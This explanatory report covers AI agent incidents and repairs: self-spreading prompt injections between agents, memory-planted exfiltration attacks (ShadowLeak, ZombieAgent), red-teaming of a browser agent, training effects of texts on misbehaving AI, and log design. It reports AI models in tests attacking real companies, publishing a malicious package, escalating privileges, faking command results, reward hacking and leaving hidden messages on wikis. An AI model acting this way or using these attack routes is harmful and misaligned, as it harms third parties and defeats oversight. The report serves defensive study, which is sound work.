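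The first agent, which the researchers had infected themselves, passed the instruction on in 61% of its encounters. Later agents did so in 55% of encounters if they had saved it in the file that loads at every start, but in only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere, mainly because they overlooked it or failed to bring it up in the next session. If each encounter has a probability *p* of infection, the instruction spreads exponentially when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which is about two at 55% and six at 17%. An operator can therefore slow the spread considerably by stopping agents from editing their own startup file.

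Susceptibility varied between models, and capability did not predict it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused throughout, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An instruction to send out secrets never spread among Haiku agents but had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. All four researchers have ties to Anthropic, which makes the two Claude models, though they have published their code and transcripts.

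The researchers also put an infected agent into a team of six coding agents that shared files and could message one another. In some trials with Gemini 3 Flash, the other agents abandoned their coding work to pursue AI supremacy over humans, although an agent issued a command to probe the network in only one trial in 20. These ideas spread much less when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. Restricting which agents could communicate with each other would therefore have helped limit the spread.

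A much simpler defence worked better. Adding a short paragraph to the agent's standing instructions, warning it about self-spreading ideas, almost completely stopped the spread between pairs of agents. The warning still worked when the researchers used their automated search against it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean their files. An attacker using other techniques might still get past the warning, since the search started from plain persuasion and did not use advanced injection methods.

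Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, obtained higher rates with a more forceful attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the intruder installed through Cline. They tested five models and delivered the instructions through web pages, add-ons and direct messages. In 2,250 trials on an isolated network, 63% of all attacks and 82% of those using add-ons succeeded. The instructions passed through up to five agents in a row. When agents had to pass on the text in messages, paraphrasing often stopped the spread, whereas a web page or add-on delivers the text unchanged.

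The attack in *AgentWorm* could also try a target repeatedly and follow up with more persuasion. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped it completely, but none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had enabled the controls that would have broken the cycle. An adapted version reached comparable rates on Hermes Agent, which a different group developed, so the weakness is not unique to OpenClaw.

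Shared documents can carry instructions too. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes agents that picked up an unwanted goal from a file, saved it in memory and wrote it into other documents. Part of the attack used an outside service to standardise the text. The agents usually checked the service's output, but they compared it with a memory that already contained the goal, so the text passed. Cleaning only the shared file would not be enough, because the goal would remain in the agents' memory and in the other documents.

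None of this amounts to an outbreak among deployed agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but their refined instructions failed to spread on it. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts weakened the effect of the instructions. A version that also used a conventional malicious script spread moderately well with Gemini 3 Flash. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but no sign that any had been very successful. The message board that OpenAI's agents built during training and testing is better evidence that useful information can spread between agents in hours, and no attacker had designed the notes on it.

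### Models trained later

A published account of a failure may end up in the training data for developers' next models. This takes months or longer, but a running agent with web access can read the account the same day. A model trained on the account might learn a particular method from it, or become generally more inclined to behave as the AI in the account did. The two studies below test the second possibility.

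In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more models, the researchers added synthetic documents that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well. These made up about 1% of the training data. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

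On questions whose scenarios matched the added synthetic documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding text about misbehaving AI raised the rate to 51%, adding text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%, and removing discussion of AI lowered it to 31%. On a second set of questions, which the researchers had held back when they wrote the documents, the rate was 40% with or without the text about misbehaving AI and 6% with the text about well-behaved AI.

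After further training to make these models helpful and safe, the one with extra bad examples was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to train away. That explanation is tentative, and they also found that some ways of adding such text caused a lasting increase in misalignment. The benefit of good examples persisted. In one comparison after safety training, the model with extra good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

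Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a narrower habit, reward hacking, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as OpenAI's agent did when it copied the software library. The researchers trained existing models on fictional documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to do this but didn't demonstrate it. In the most capable model of one series, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents that described Claude as never doing it reduced the rate to 3.5%. A smaller model in the series showed no increase.

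Realistic further training removed most of the worst effects, including attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. In another experiment, models trained on the documents seemed normal after an initial round of further training, but showed more reward-seeking behavior when the researchers then placed them in a setting that encouraged it. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary.

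*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post about this research, argues that publishing descriptions of how AI might fail could make later systems more likely to fail in those ways. The experiments give only limited support for withholding an incident report on these grounds. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples, equivalent to 550,000 reports of 10,000 tokens each, and saw a six-point rise in bad behavior that mostly vanished outside the scenarios the examples covered. One more report is unlikely to affect later systems much. The total volume of writing about AI may matter more, because removing such writing made a noticeable difference in the same study. Developers can filter that material or add good examples without asking anyone to keep an incident secret.

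### Whether publicity causes the spread

The case against publicizing a failure is that it tells attackers what to do. The 2024 experiment supports this, because the same agent did far better when given a description of the flaw. The history of a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint also supports it. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited that flaw before there was a patch, and three more did so after patches came out in late July 2025. The later groups may have learned from the announcement, but they could also have learned from the patch or the earlier attackers.

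Many attackers, probably including Cline's, start before a flaw is announced. In almost a quarter of the cases Garrity counted for early 2026, attacks began on or before the day the flaw's CVE entry was published. However, Garrity explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some flaws had already become public by other means, so his figures overstate how often attackers act on knowledge that nobody else has.

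If publication regularly caused attacks, more publications should also bring more attacks. In the first half of 2026, the number of published CVE entries rose 45% over the previous six months, but the number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose only 10%. Attackers seem to choose a limited number of targets. Many of the additional entries may be useless to them, so these totals are weak evidence of what happens when someone publishes a serious and easily reused flaw.

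Keeping a flaw secret also works only while nobody else finds it. Several people can find the same weakness: of Wang and colleagues' 496 workflows, 153 overlapped with earlier reports. These were not all clearly independent discoveries, because Aikido had already described the pattern and everyone knew what to look for. AI tools should make rediscovery more common by letting more people search. So far, though, Garrity has found that attackers used only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, about the same proportion as for flaws in general.

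Public records also distort the comparison. Bettini (2026), also of VulnCheck, reports confirmed attacks on about 1% of vulnerabilities in 2025. Someone who looks only at famous attacks will find that many followed a publication, but will miss the large majority of publications that no known attack followed. Defenders also know what to look for after publication, so they can detect later attacks more easily than earlier ones. Even then, the lists of exploited flaws are incomplete. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines to attract intruders, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on 61 of the newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were on CISA's list.

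The problem is worse for AI agents, because a failure usually enters the record only when an operator, a victim or a researcher makes it public. Researchers have no comparable set of unpublicised failures from which to estimate how often those recur. If an operator keeps a failure quiet and hears of no similar failure elsewhere, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recurred, because other operators may also be keeping quiet.

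## Repairing the fault and testing the repair

An operator can rarely find out who has learned of a failure, so during a repair it is safest to assume that an attacker has. The operator should therefore first withdraw the affected function, then revoke credentials, look for anything the failure left behind, repair the cause, test the repair and restore the function in stages.

### From withdrawal to restart

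The invoice company, whose coding agent leaked a token after reading a stranger's bug report, should first stop the agent from reading such reports. If it replaced the token first, another report with injected instructions could make the agent leak the new one. Developers can read the reports themselves in the meantime, which slows the company's work but doesn't stop it.

Next, staff should revoke every credential the agent could reach, including any that show no sign of theft. They should then try each old credential and confirm that the system refuses it. Rizwan reports that Cline now requires its staff to do this, after overlooking one stolen token. Cline has also stopped using permanent npm tokens. Only an automated process on GitHub can now publish its command-line version, and each release carries a signed record of the code and the run that produced it.

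The search for leftovers covers the agent's memory, instruction files, temporary storage and any documents it has edited. After the February intrusion, Cline checked every release since the flawed process began, in all four places where it distributes software. It compared its npm packages with the source code file by file and found only the unauthorised release it already knew about. It also stopped using shared temporary storage in any process that handles publishing credentials.

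Removing a bad instruction is harder when an agent learns from its own work. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers related to agents that update their own memory, tools or procedures. They point out that stored text can gain authority as an agent reuses it. A sentence that did no harm in a web page may become a saved note, and later a rule that the agent follows in every task. Deleting the note would leave the rule in place. One working route is enough to prove that an attack is possible, but an operator can prove a recovery only by checking every place from which the bad instruction could return. Chen and colleagues found little research that checks a repair this thoroughly, or that retests the agent after it resumes learning.

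Once the search is complete, the company repairs the cause and tests the result. It should first run the original attack several times against the old version in a sandbox. If the attack fails there, its failure against the new version doesn't show that the repair worked. The tests should then cover reworded attacks and other tasks with the same weakness. They should also cover ordinary work, because the company will soon undo a repair that makes the agent useless.

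The test results apply only to the version that staff tested. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise operators to record every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever the change affects. Under this rule, a routine model upgrade months later can require staff to retest a repair, even if nobody has changed the repair itself.

The company can then restore the function gradually, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. The agent might start with old bug reports and no credentials, then handle new reports with permission only to read code, and finally regain permission to submit corrections. Somebody has to watch it throughout, and the company should decide beforehand which events would send it back a stage.

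### Choosing a repair

Operators have five main ways to repair an agent. The ratings below are rough, because no study has compared all five on the same failure.

| Repair | Speed | Cost | Resistance to variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's instructions | Minutes to hours | Very low | Uncertain, since the model may not follow them |
| Filter what the agent reads | Hours to days | Low, plus false alarms | Low against well-disguised attacks |
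| Retrain the model | Usually weeks | High, and only the model's developer can usually do it | Moderate, and best against attacks like those in training |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | Hours to days | The agent can do less | High for the actions it rules out |
| Remove the function | Minutes to hours | Users lose the function | Highest, if all its access goes too |

Changing an agent's instructions sometimes works much better than expected, as Papadopoulos and colleagues found with a short warning about self-spreading ideas. Such a warning still relies on each model to recognise the danger, so an operator would have to retest it with every new model.

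A more basic problem for filters is that effective prompt injections increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people, as OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains. They look like ordinary business messages and give a plausible reason for whatever they ask. To catch one, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. In OpenAI's experience, filters usually miss these fully developed attacks.

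OpenAI recommends limiting what an agent could do if an attacker misled it. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and training won't prevent every mistake, so the employer's software caps the size of a refund. Similarly, an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action worth misusing. Removing or restricting that action protects against the attack however the attacker words the message.

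These repairs also work on different timescales, so an operator can combine them. It can remove a function on the day of the failure, restore it a week later with fewer permissions, and widen those permissions if a retrained model proves more resistant. Cline removed its triage agent and will limit any future automation of this kind to reading, with no access to the command line.

### AIR turns incidents into standing rules

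An operator with many agents could automate part of this work. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that detects an incident, has the agent clean up after itself and then writes a rule to prevent a repeat.

Developers start by writing incident rules in plain language. Each rule names the tool that triggers a check, describes what counts as an incident and lists the steps for cleaning up. In one example, the agent checks after every code run whether a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, confirms no other sensitive files remain exposed and ends the task.

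AIR then has the agent use the incident to write a second kind of rule, called a guardrail rule. In this example, the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders. AIR checks every later plan against its guardrail rules before the agent acts, so it can prevent a repeat.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on published sets of risky tasks with three types of agent, all running GPT-5, which wrote code, did household tasks in a simulation or used a web browser. AIR detected 729 of the 757 incidents the agents caused, and in 716 cases it produced a guardrail rule that prevented the same incident from recurring. These totals come from people's judgments of each run. The figures for one type of coding fault are puzzling because they credit AIR with detecting 19 incidents but preventing 25, although it was supposed to write a rule only after detecting an incident.

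A second experiment measured recurrence. The researchers ran the same sample of tasks three times and let AIR add or refine guardrail rules after each incident.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrail rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules stopped 54 coding incidents, so a typical rule covered several related tasks, which is better than patching a single case. But the agents faced the same tasks in every round, and nobody rewrote those tasks to get past the new rules. The experiment therefore shows that AIR can prevent repeats of an incident and closely related incidents. It did not test whether AIR can withstand an attacker.

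The first incident also has to happen before AIR can learn from it. In 18 of the 25 categories of coding task, the researchers did not measure clean-up because the agent could not undo the harm. For example, a file an agent has posted online stays exposed. AIR also relies on the agent to judge its own actions, and an injection that has misled the agent about its task might mislead it about the check too.

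AIR did not mistake any of 50 harmless household tasks or 35 harmless browser tasks for incidents, but the browser test was fairly weak because the agent completed only eight of its tasks. These results don't measure how often a growing collection of guardrail rules would block legitimate plans, which could become the bigger problem over months of use. The checks also made harmless tasks take 40–44% longer.

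For the main tests, developers wrote the incident rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so they knew what to look for. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection ranged from 85% for coding to 96% for household tasks. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that would miss other dangerous objects. Others required impossible clean-ups, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people should review such rules before use.

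### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Researchers at Radware, a security company, did look for a variant in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can read a user's email and search the web to write a report. They found that an email with hidden instructions could make the agent send personal information to an outside web address, even if the user never opened the email. They called the weakness ShadowLeak and reported it to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, OpenAI had fixed it by early August and marked the case as resolved on 3 September. Radware saw no sign that attackers had used it.

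That same month, Radware reported a successor, ZombieAgent. By then ChatGPT had a rule against modifying web addresses it received, which kept it from adding private information to them. ShadowLeak had depended on adding information to an address, so this rule was probably at least part of the fix for it. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* explains that Radware got information out without modifying any address. OpenAI released a further fix on 16 December.

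Radware (2026) says its researchers built ZombieAgent on what they had learned from ShadowLeak. The agent still read strangers' text, had access to private information and could contact outside addresses, so the researchers did not need to discover a new kind of weakness. After the rule blocked one way of combining these abilities, they found another.

ZombieAgent could also leave instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI normally prevented ChatGPT from using this memory in the same conversation as connected services such as email, but the planted instructions got around the restriction. They could then make ChatGPT keep leaking information in later conversations. Closing the leak would not remove these instructions, so a full repair would also have to delete them from ChatGPT's memory. SecurityWeek gives a date for the fix but doesn't report whether it included searching users'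 stored memories for planted instructions.

Both weaknesses were in a commercial product, but the known attacks were Radware's demonstrations. Radware sells security products, so it has an interest in making the danger sound serious. But its evidence that an earlier protection failed is credible, because OpenAI issued a second fix.

In January 2026, OpenAI described a broader safeguard in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. An agent may automatically open an address only if an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. The program that builds the index has no access to users' conversations, so an address in the index is much less likely to contain a user's private information. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the visit. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because such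 sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and because frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

This should withstand variants better than the earlier rule. An address invented to carry one person's information would normally be missing from the index, whether the agent had modified the address or received it in that form. The safeguard covers only leaks through web addresses. It doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, and OpenAI calls the wider problem "not a one-time fix".

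### Repeated hardening of a browser agent

OpenAI repeatedly attacks and repairs Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. The agent can click and type on any site where the user is logged in, so it constantly reads text from strangers while it has access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack the agent.

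The attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the Atlas agent would respond, including its reasoning. The attacker uses the result to revise the injection, and can repeat this several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI trains the attacker by rewarding successful attacks. It found attacks that required dozens or even hundreds of steps, and some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent, misled by an email, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

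OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that still succeed. It also uses records of those attacks to improve monitoring, standing instructions and other safeguards around the model. In December 2025 it gave all Atlas users a newly trained model after this process uncovered a new class of attack. If outsiders attack the product, OpenAI can copy their techniques and run them through the same process.

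In this search, OpenAI can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot, and it can use far more computing power than most attackers. But it published no success rates from before and after the December update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

Outside tests support that expectation. At the 2026 Black Hat conference, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on several companies' browser agents. Zenity was co-founded by Michael Bargury, who recovered the deleted Cline bug report. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that Atlas had the strongest protections of the products tested, but the researchers still made it message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. When OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant to do it, and the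 assistant complied. Restricting one agent may achieve little if it can pass the job to another.

Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January, within weeks of the December update, so it is unclear whether the attacks worked on the newly trained model. OpenAI says it strengthened Atlas again during 2026. Repeated hardening seems to have made Atlas harder to attack than its competitors, but the agent still needs limits on what it can do.

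### What a clean test can show

One successful test is too few to show that a repair has worked. In OpenAI's tests, a 2025 attack email that closely resembles Radware's description of ShadowLeak worked half the time with one particular request. At that rate, three attempts in a row would all fail one time in eight even if the agent had not been repaired.

Suppose the company runs 300 independent trials after the repair and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

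(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the repaired agent completes 300 trials without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. A higher rate would produce 300 clean trials less than 5% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. If the agent meets the same kind of situation 100,000 times a day, it could therefore fail up to about 1,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that.

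| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures per 100,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 5.8% | about 5,800 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 10 |

AIR's clean record on 50 harmless household tasks, for example, is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6% on tasks of that kind.

The company must also count how often the agent meets the conditions it was tested under. If all 300 trials were attacks, the limit applies to each attack, and most of the agent's 100,000 daily tasks may contain none. Pan and colleagues warn that a count of failures is not a rate unless someone also records how often the system was in use. Otherwise, two failures in a month could mean that the repair works well or that the agent hardly ran.

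The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the agent will encounter in use. Running one injected message 300 times shows how the agent responds to that message, but little about how it responds to others. A better test uses many different attacks, preferably including some written by people who did not design the repair.

The second assumption fails when attackers adapt. They study the repair, discard attacks that fail and keep changing those that almost work, rather than picking attacks at random from the company's test set. Once they find an attack that succeeds, they can use it on every customer, so a weakness that affected 1% of test messages could appear in most of the real attacks. In that case, the limit of 1,000 failures is too low.

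Repetition alone helps an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Published defences have often done well in their designers' tests and much worse against attackers who adapted to them. Companies can include such attackers in their tests. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and described even a 1% success rate as a "meaningful risk".

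More trials would help the invoice company compare repairs, but 30,000 clean results against known attacks can't show that an unknown attack would fail. The company would gain more by also making sure that a successful injection can't reach any valuable token.

### Conditions for a one-time fix

A one-time fix can be enough if the operator removes both the function and everything it could reach. Cline removed its triage agent but left one token active, so its fix did not meet this condition.

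OpenAI made a similar removal in its commercial service, ChatGPT, which runs different users' code in separate containers, or isolated computing environments. Check Point Research found that these containers could all reach one internal package server and leave data there for one another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that, in a demonstration, the researchers used the server to obtain email from another account. The server ran Artifactory, the same software on which OpenAI's test agents had built their message board. OpenAI told Check Point that it had taken the server out of service.

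Removing the server stops anyone from sending messages through it, so this repair needs no further testing against reworded attacks. OpenAI's failed repair in July, by contrast, only replaced one package server with another. Even with the server gone, messages might still pass through another service that all the containers can reach, and Check Point warns that other companies' assistants may share the design.

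A fix to ordinary software, like the one to Claude Code, can also last. The operator should keep an automated test that fails if someone reverses the change. For the invoice company, moving the token out of the agent's reach would last just as long, if no other file contains a copy.

An agent still needs continuing safeguards after a repair if it reads text from strangers and can do something harmful. This remains the case after changing its instructions, adding filters or retraining it. It also remains the case after narrowing its permissions, except for the actions the agent can no longer take.

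The operator should withdraw the function again and look for the part of the cause it missed if a supposedly final repair proves incomplete. For example, a system might accept a credential that staff thought they had revoked, an instruction deleted from the agent's memory might reappear, a variant might succeed in a later test, or a colleague might restore the function under another name.

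## Keeping records of what agents do

When a repair proves incomplete, staff looking for what they missed can search only the records made at the time. Outsiders could roughly date the theft of Cline's token because GitHub's public archives still held a deleted bug report. Most agents work in private, so usually only the operator can keep such a record. A good log lets an outsider, such as an investigator or an affected company, reconstruct an incident without relying on the operator's memory or the agent's explanation.

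### What a log should contain

Logs usually cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper. The paper argues that these records are not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated a task or who was supposed to check it. An agent's log should therefore also include its instructions, the material it read, each permission decision, the credential it used and an identifier that links it to related agents.

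Here is an invented entry for the moment when the invoice company's agent leaked its token.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:32:07 UTC | When did this happen? |
| Identifier | Session 7F3A, step 23, started by session 7E90 | Which other agents took part? |
| Versions | Model 4.2, harness 1.18 | Which version should staff test? |
| Instructions | Standing instructions, revision 56; request: "Fix the export error in report 812" | What was the agent's task? |
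| Material read | Bug report 812, from an outside account; full copy stored | What could have misled the agent? |
| Tool call | Web request sending a settings file to an outside address | What did the agent do? |
| Permission decision | Allowed by rule 14; no person asked | Which safeguard failed to stop it? |
| Credential | None for this request; the file held repository token 03 | What must staff revoke? |
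| Result | Address accepted the file | Did the data get out? |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint A91C | Has anyone altered the log? |

The harness should write these entries, since a model might leave something out or describe it wrongly. When the harness shortens the text of a long session, the log should include both versions, because the agent acts on the short one and an important instruction may appear only in the long one.

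The identifier matters most when many agents work at once. OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the package server, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had done what.

### Protecting the log from the agent

Dehghantanha points out that attackers may try to hide what they did and that an insider could switch logging off. An agent with access to a command line could also edit a log inside its own sandbox. The harness should therefore send each entry straight to storage outside the sandbox, using a credential the agent cannot reach. The storage should be append-only, meaning the harness can add entries but not change or delete them.

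Numbering the entries makes simple deletions visible, because entry 22 would be followed by entry 24. To reveal subtler changes, each entry can carry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry's text and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the text of entry *n*, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and *H* is the function that calculates it. If someone changes entry 23, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored with entry 24. A person who controlled the whole store could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the operator should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system. Deleting the last few entries breaks no link, but it removes the entry that normally closes a session. A missing closing entry can also mean that the software crashed, so somebody has to check which happened.

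These methods only reveal changes made after the harness wrote an entry. If an agent fakes the result of a command, as some of OpenAI's did, the harness records it as if it were real, and the fingerprints all still match. Staff need a second record from outside the sandbox, such as a network log, to compare with the first. If the network log contains an outgoing connection that no tool call explains, either the agent's log is incomplete or something else was running in the sandbox.

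### Anthropic's search of its past tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the stored transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It used AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That day it found signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs.

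All six came from tests built by an outside partner, Irregular, whose machines had internet access by mistake. Each test asked the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Anthropic describes what the models did instead:

- In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's production data.
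- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials that let the model into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Six in 141,006 runs can't be read as a failure rate, because Anthropic chose runs where internet access seemed possible, and nobody has published how many of them had access or gave the model a reason to use it.

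The earliest of these runs took place in April, and Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Lowenstein Sandler, in an alert republished by Mondaq, notes that in both this case and OpenAI's, the company that caused the harm held the main record and examined it only after something outside the company prompted it to. The firm advises other companies to check whether they could use their own logs to tell an intruding agent from routine automated traffic, and whether they could establish when a software package entered their systems.

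### The incident the search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. The machines in these tests had also been online, and one run, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes how the model accidentally made its target unreachable by creating a conflict between two network addresses. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness stopped it from doing so. It then found a password for an outside organisation's machine, made itself an administrator and collected more credentials until it had used up its token allowance. It also read one person's private information, according to The Indian Express (2026).

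Anthropic missed the incident because of a mistake in choosing what to examine. The incident was not among the 141,006 runs, so reading them more carefully would not have uncovered it. ITPro attributes the miss to Anthropic's reliance on AI, and the AI search may have left these transcripts out. The record had existed since January but was useless for seven months because no search covered it.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

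Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that none remain. A search that detects each incident with probability *r* finds all four with probability *r*⁴, so a search that detects only about 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The first stage would also discard a run in which an agent did damage inside a private network without leaving any sign of internet access.

Outsiders sometimes hold records of agents' activity that the operator has not yet searched. In September, while OpenAI was still reviewing its own records, independent investigators found that its agents had used ten more websites as message boards. Many were wikis, where the agents left text for one another in edits and comments. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing cases in order of severity and had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

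### The agent's reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Logs should include this reasoning, but investigators can trust it too much. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim, conceding that it had relied on what the models said they believed.

To test the claim, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with the evidence edited. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also restarted the internal research model, which continued the attack in most of these trials, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance. An operator can run such experiments only if it has kept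 the full transcript and the exact version of the model.

The reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer too. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a model that checks finished sessions, the reviewer flagged only about 1% of the actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the same reviewer caught the internal research model only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning. Logs should therefore store reasoning separately from actions and results, so that a reviewer can examine the session with and without the reasoning.

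### Cost, sampling and privacy

If a company's agents complete one million sessions a day and each session produces 200 kilobytes of logs, the company accumulates 200 gigabytes a day, or about 37 terabytes in six months. Storing all of it would cost about $925 a month, at an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month. Longer tasks produce larger logs. Anthropic's seven affected runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and one contained more than 1,800 actions.

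Searching the logs can cost far more than storing them. A 200-kilobyte log is roughly 50,000 tokens, so reading a million of them a day would cost $50,000, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens. If a cheap filter first removed 98% of the sessions, as Anthropic's first stage did, reading the rest would cost about $1,000 a day, but any incident in the removed sessions would go unread.

An operator could save money by keeping a random sample of logs, but serious failures are rare, so a sample could miss them. If Anthropic had kept one run in ten, it would have had a 53% chance of losing all six runs it found in July (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Keeping full logs only for risky sessions works better if the operator knows which ones are risky. Anthropic thought these tests were offline, so a rule that saved logs only for tests with internet access would have discarded theirs. A safer compromise is to keep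 everything for a few months, then reduce older sessions to a short record of times, tools, credentials and outside addresses.

Complete logs create a privacy problem because they contain whatever the agent read, including customers' emails and sometimes passwords. Anyone who broke into the log store could take all of it. The operator can record a credential's name instead of its value, limit who may open the logs, and delete personal material earlier than the rest. But deleting a customer's message may also delete the injected instruction that caused a failure. Privacy also limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic has published a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but in July it said it could not yet release the other transcripts without exposing the organisations affected.

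### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 12 specifies log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the people who verified the results. The article doesn't mention tool calls or credentials, or require append-only logs.

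Engineers have to decide which specific records will meet these general duties. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide recommends logging each use of a model, with identifiers that let staff trace the data and process that produced it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the same minimum for companies that provide such systems. Six months may be too short for a failure that nobody notices. Anthropic would have lost the record of its January incident before August if it had deleted transcripts after exactly six months.

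These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
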